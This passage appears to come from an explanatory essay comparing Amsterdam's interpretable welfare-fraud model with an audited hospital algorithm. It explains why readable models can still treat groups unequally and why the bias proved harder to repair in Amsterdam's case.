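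Anyone with access to the model could have read all 15 curves before the pilot without foreseeing this. The curves show what the model does with an entry, but how often it wrongly flags women also depends on which women apply and what is in their files. Suppose a rule flags everyone with three or more past addresses. If 20% of honest applicants in group A and 10% in group B have moved that often, the rule wrongly flags honest applicants in group A at twice the rate. If those figures are reversed among next year's applicants, the same rule will be biased against group B. This may not be what happened in Amsterdam, but it shows why a complete causal explanation of every decision does not reveal how a model will treat different groups.

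The city, like the hospital's auditors, found the problem by comparing results between groups. The model's readability helped with a narrower question, by letting staff confirm that it contained no curve for nationality and see how it used each permitted entry. A deep network trained on the same 15 facts could have combined them in ways that nobody noticed. Readability would also have let a caseworker tell a flagged applicant that the number of addresses had raised her score, and she could have answered that two of them were the same flat with different spellings.

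One city's pilot can't show that readable models are no fairer than others, and training on more past cases might have produced a better model. Some critics would say the city should have taken the Participation Council's objections more seriously at the start. The council was worried about whether the city should use such a model on people who depend on welfare, which nobody could have settled by reading the model's curves.

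The two systems also differed in how easy they were to repair. The hospital's auditors knew little about the algorithm's internal steps, but they identified a decision to change, and changing it removed most of the measured bias. Amsterdam's developers could read every step of their model, but when they changed the weights of the past cases, the bias moved from one group to another. They had no other change to try that they could confidently defend to the people it would affect.
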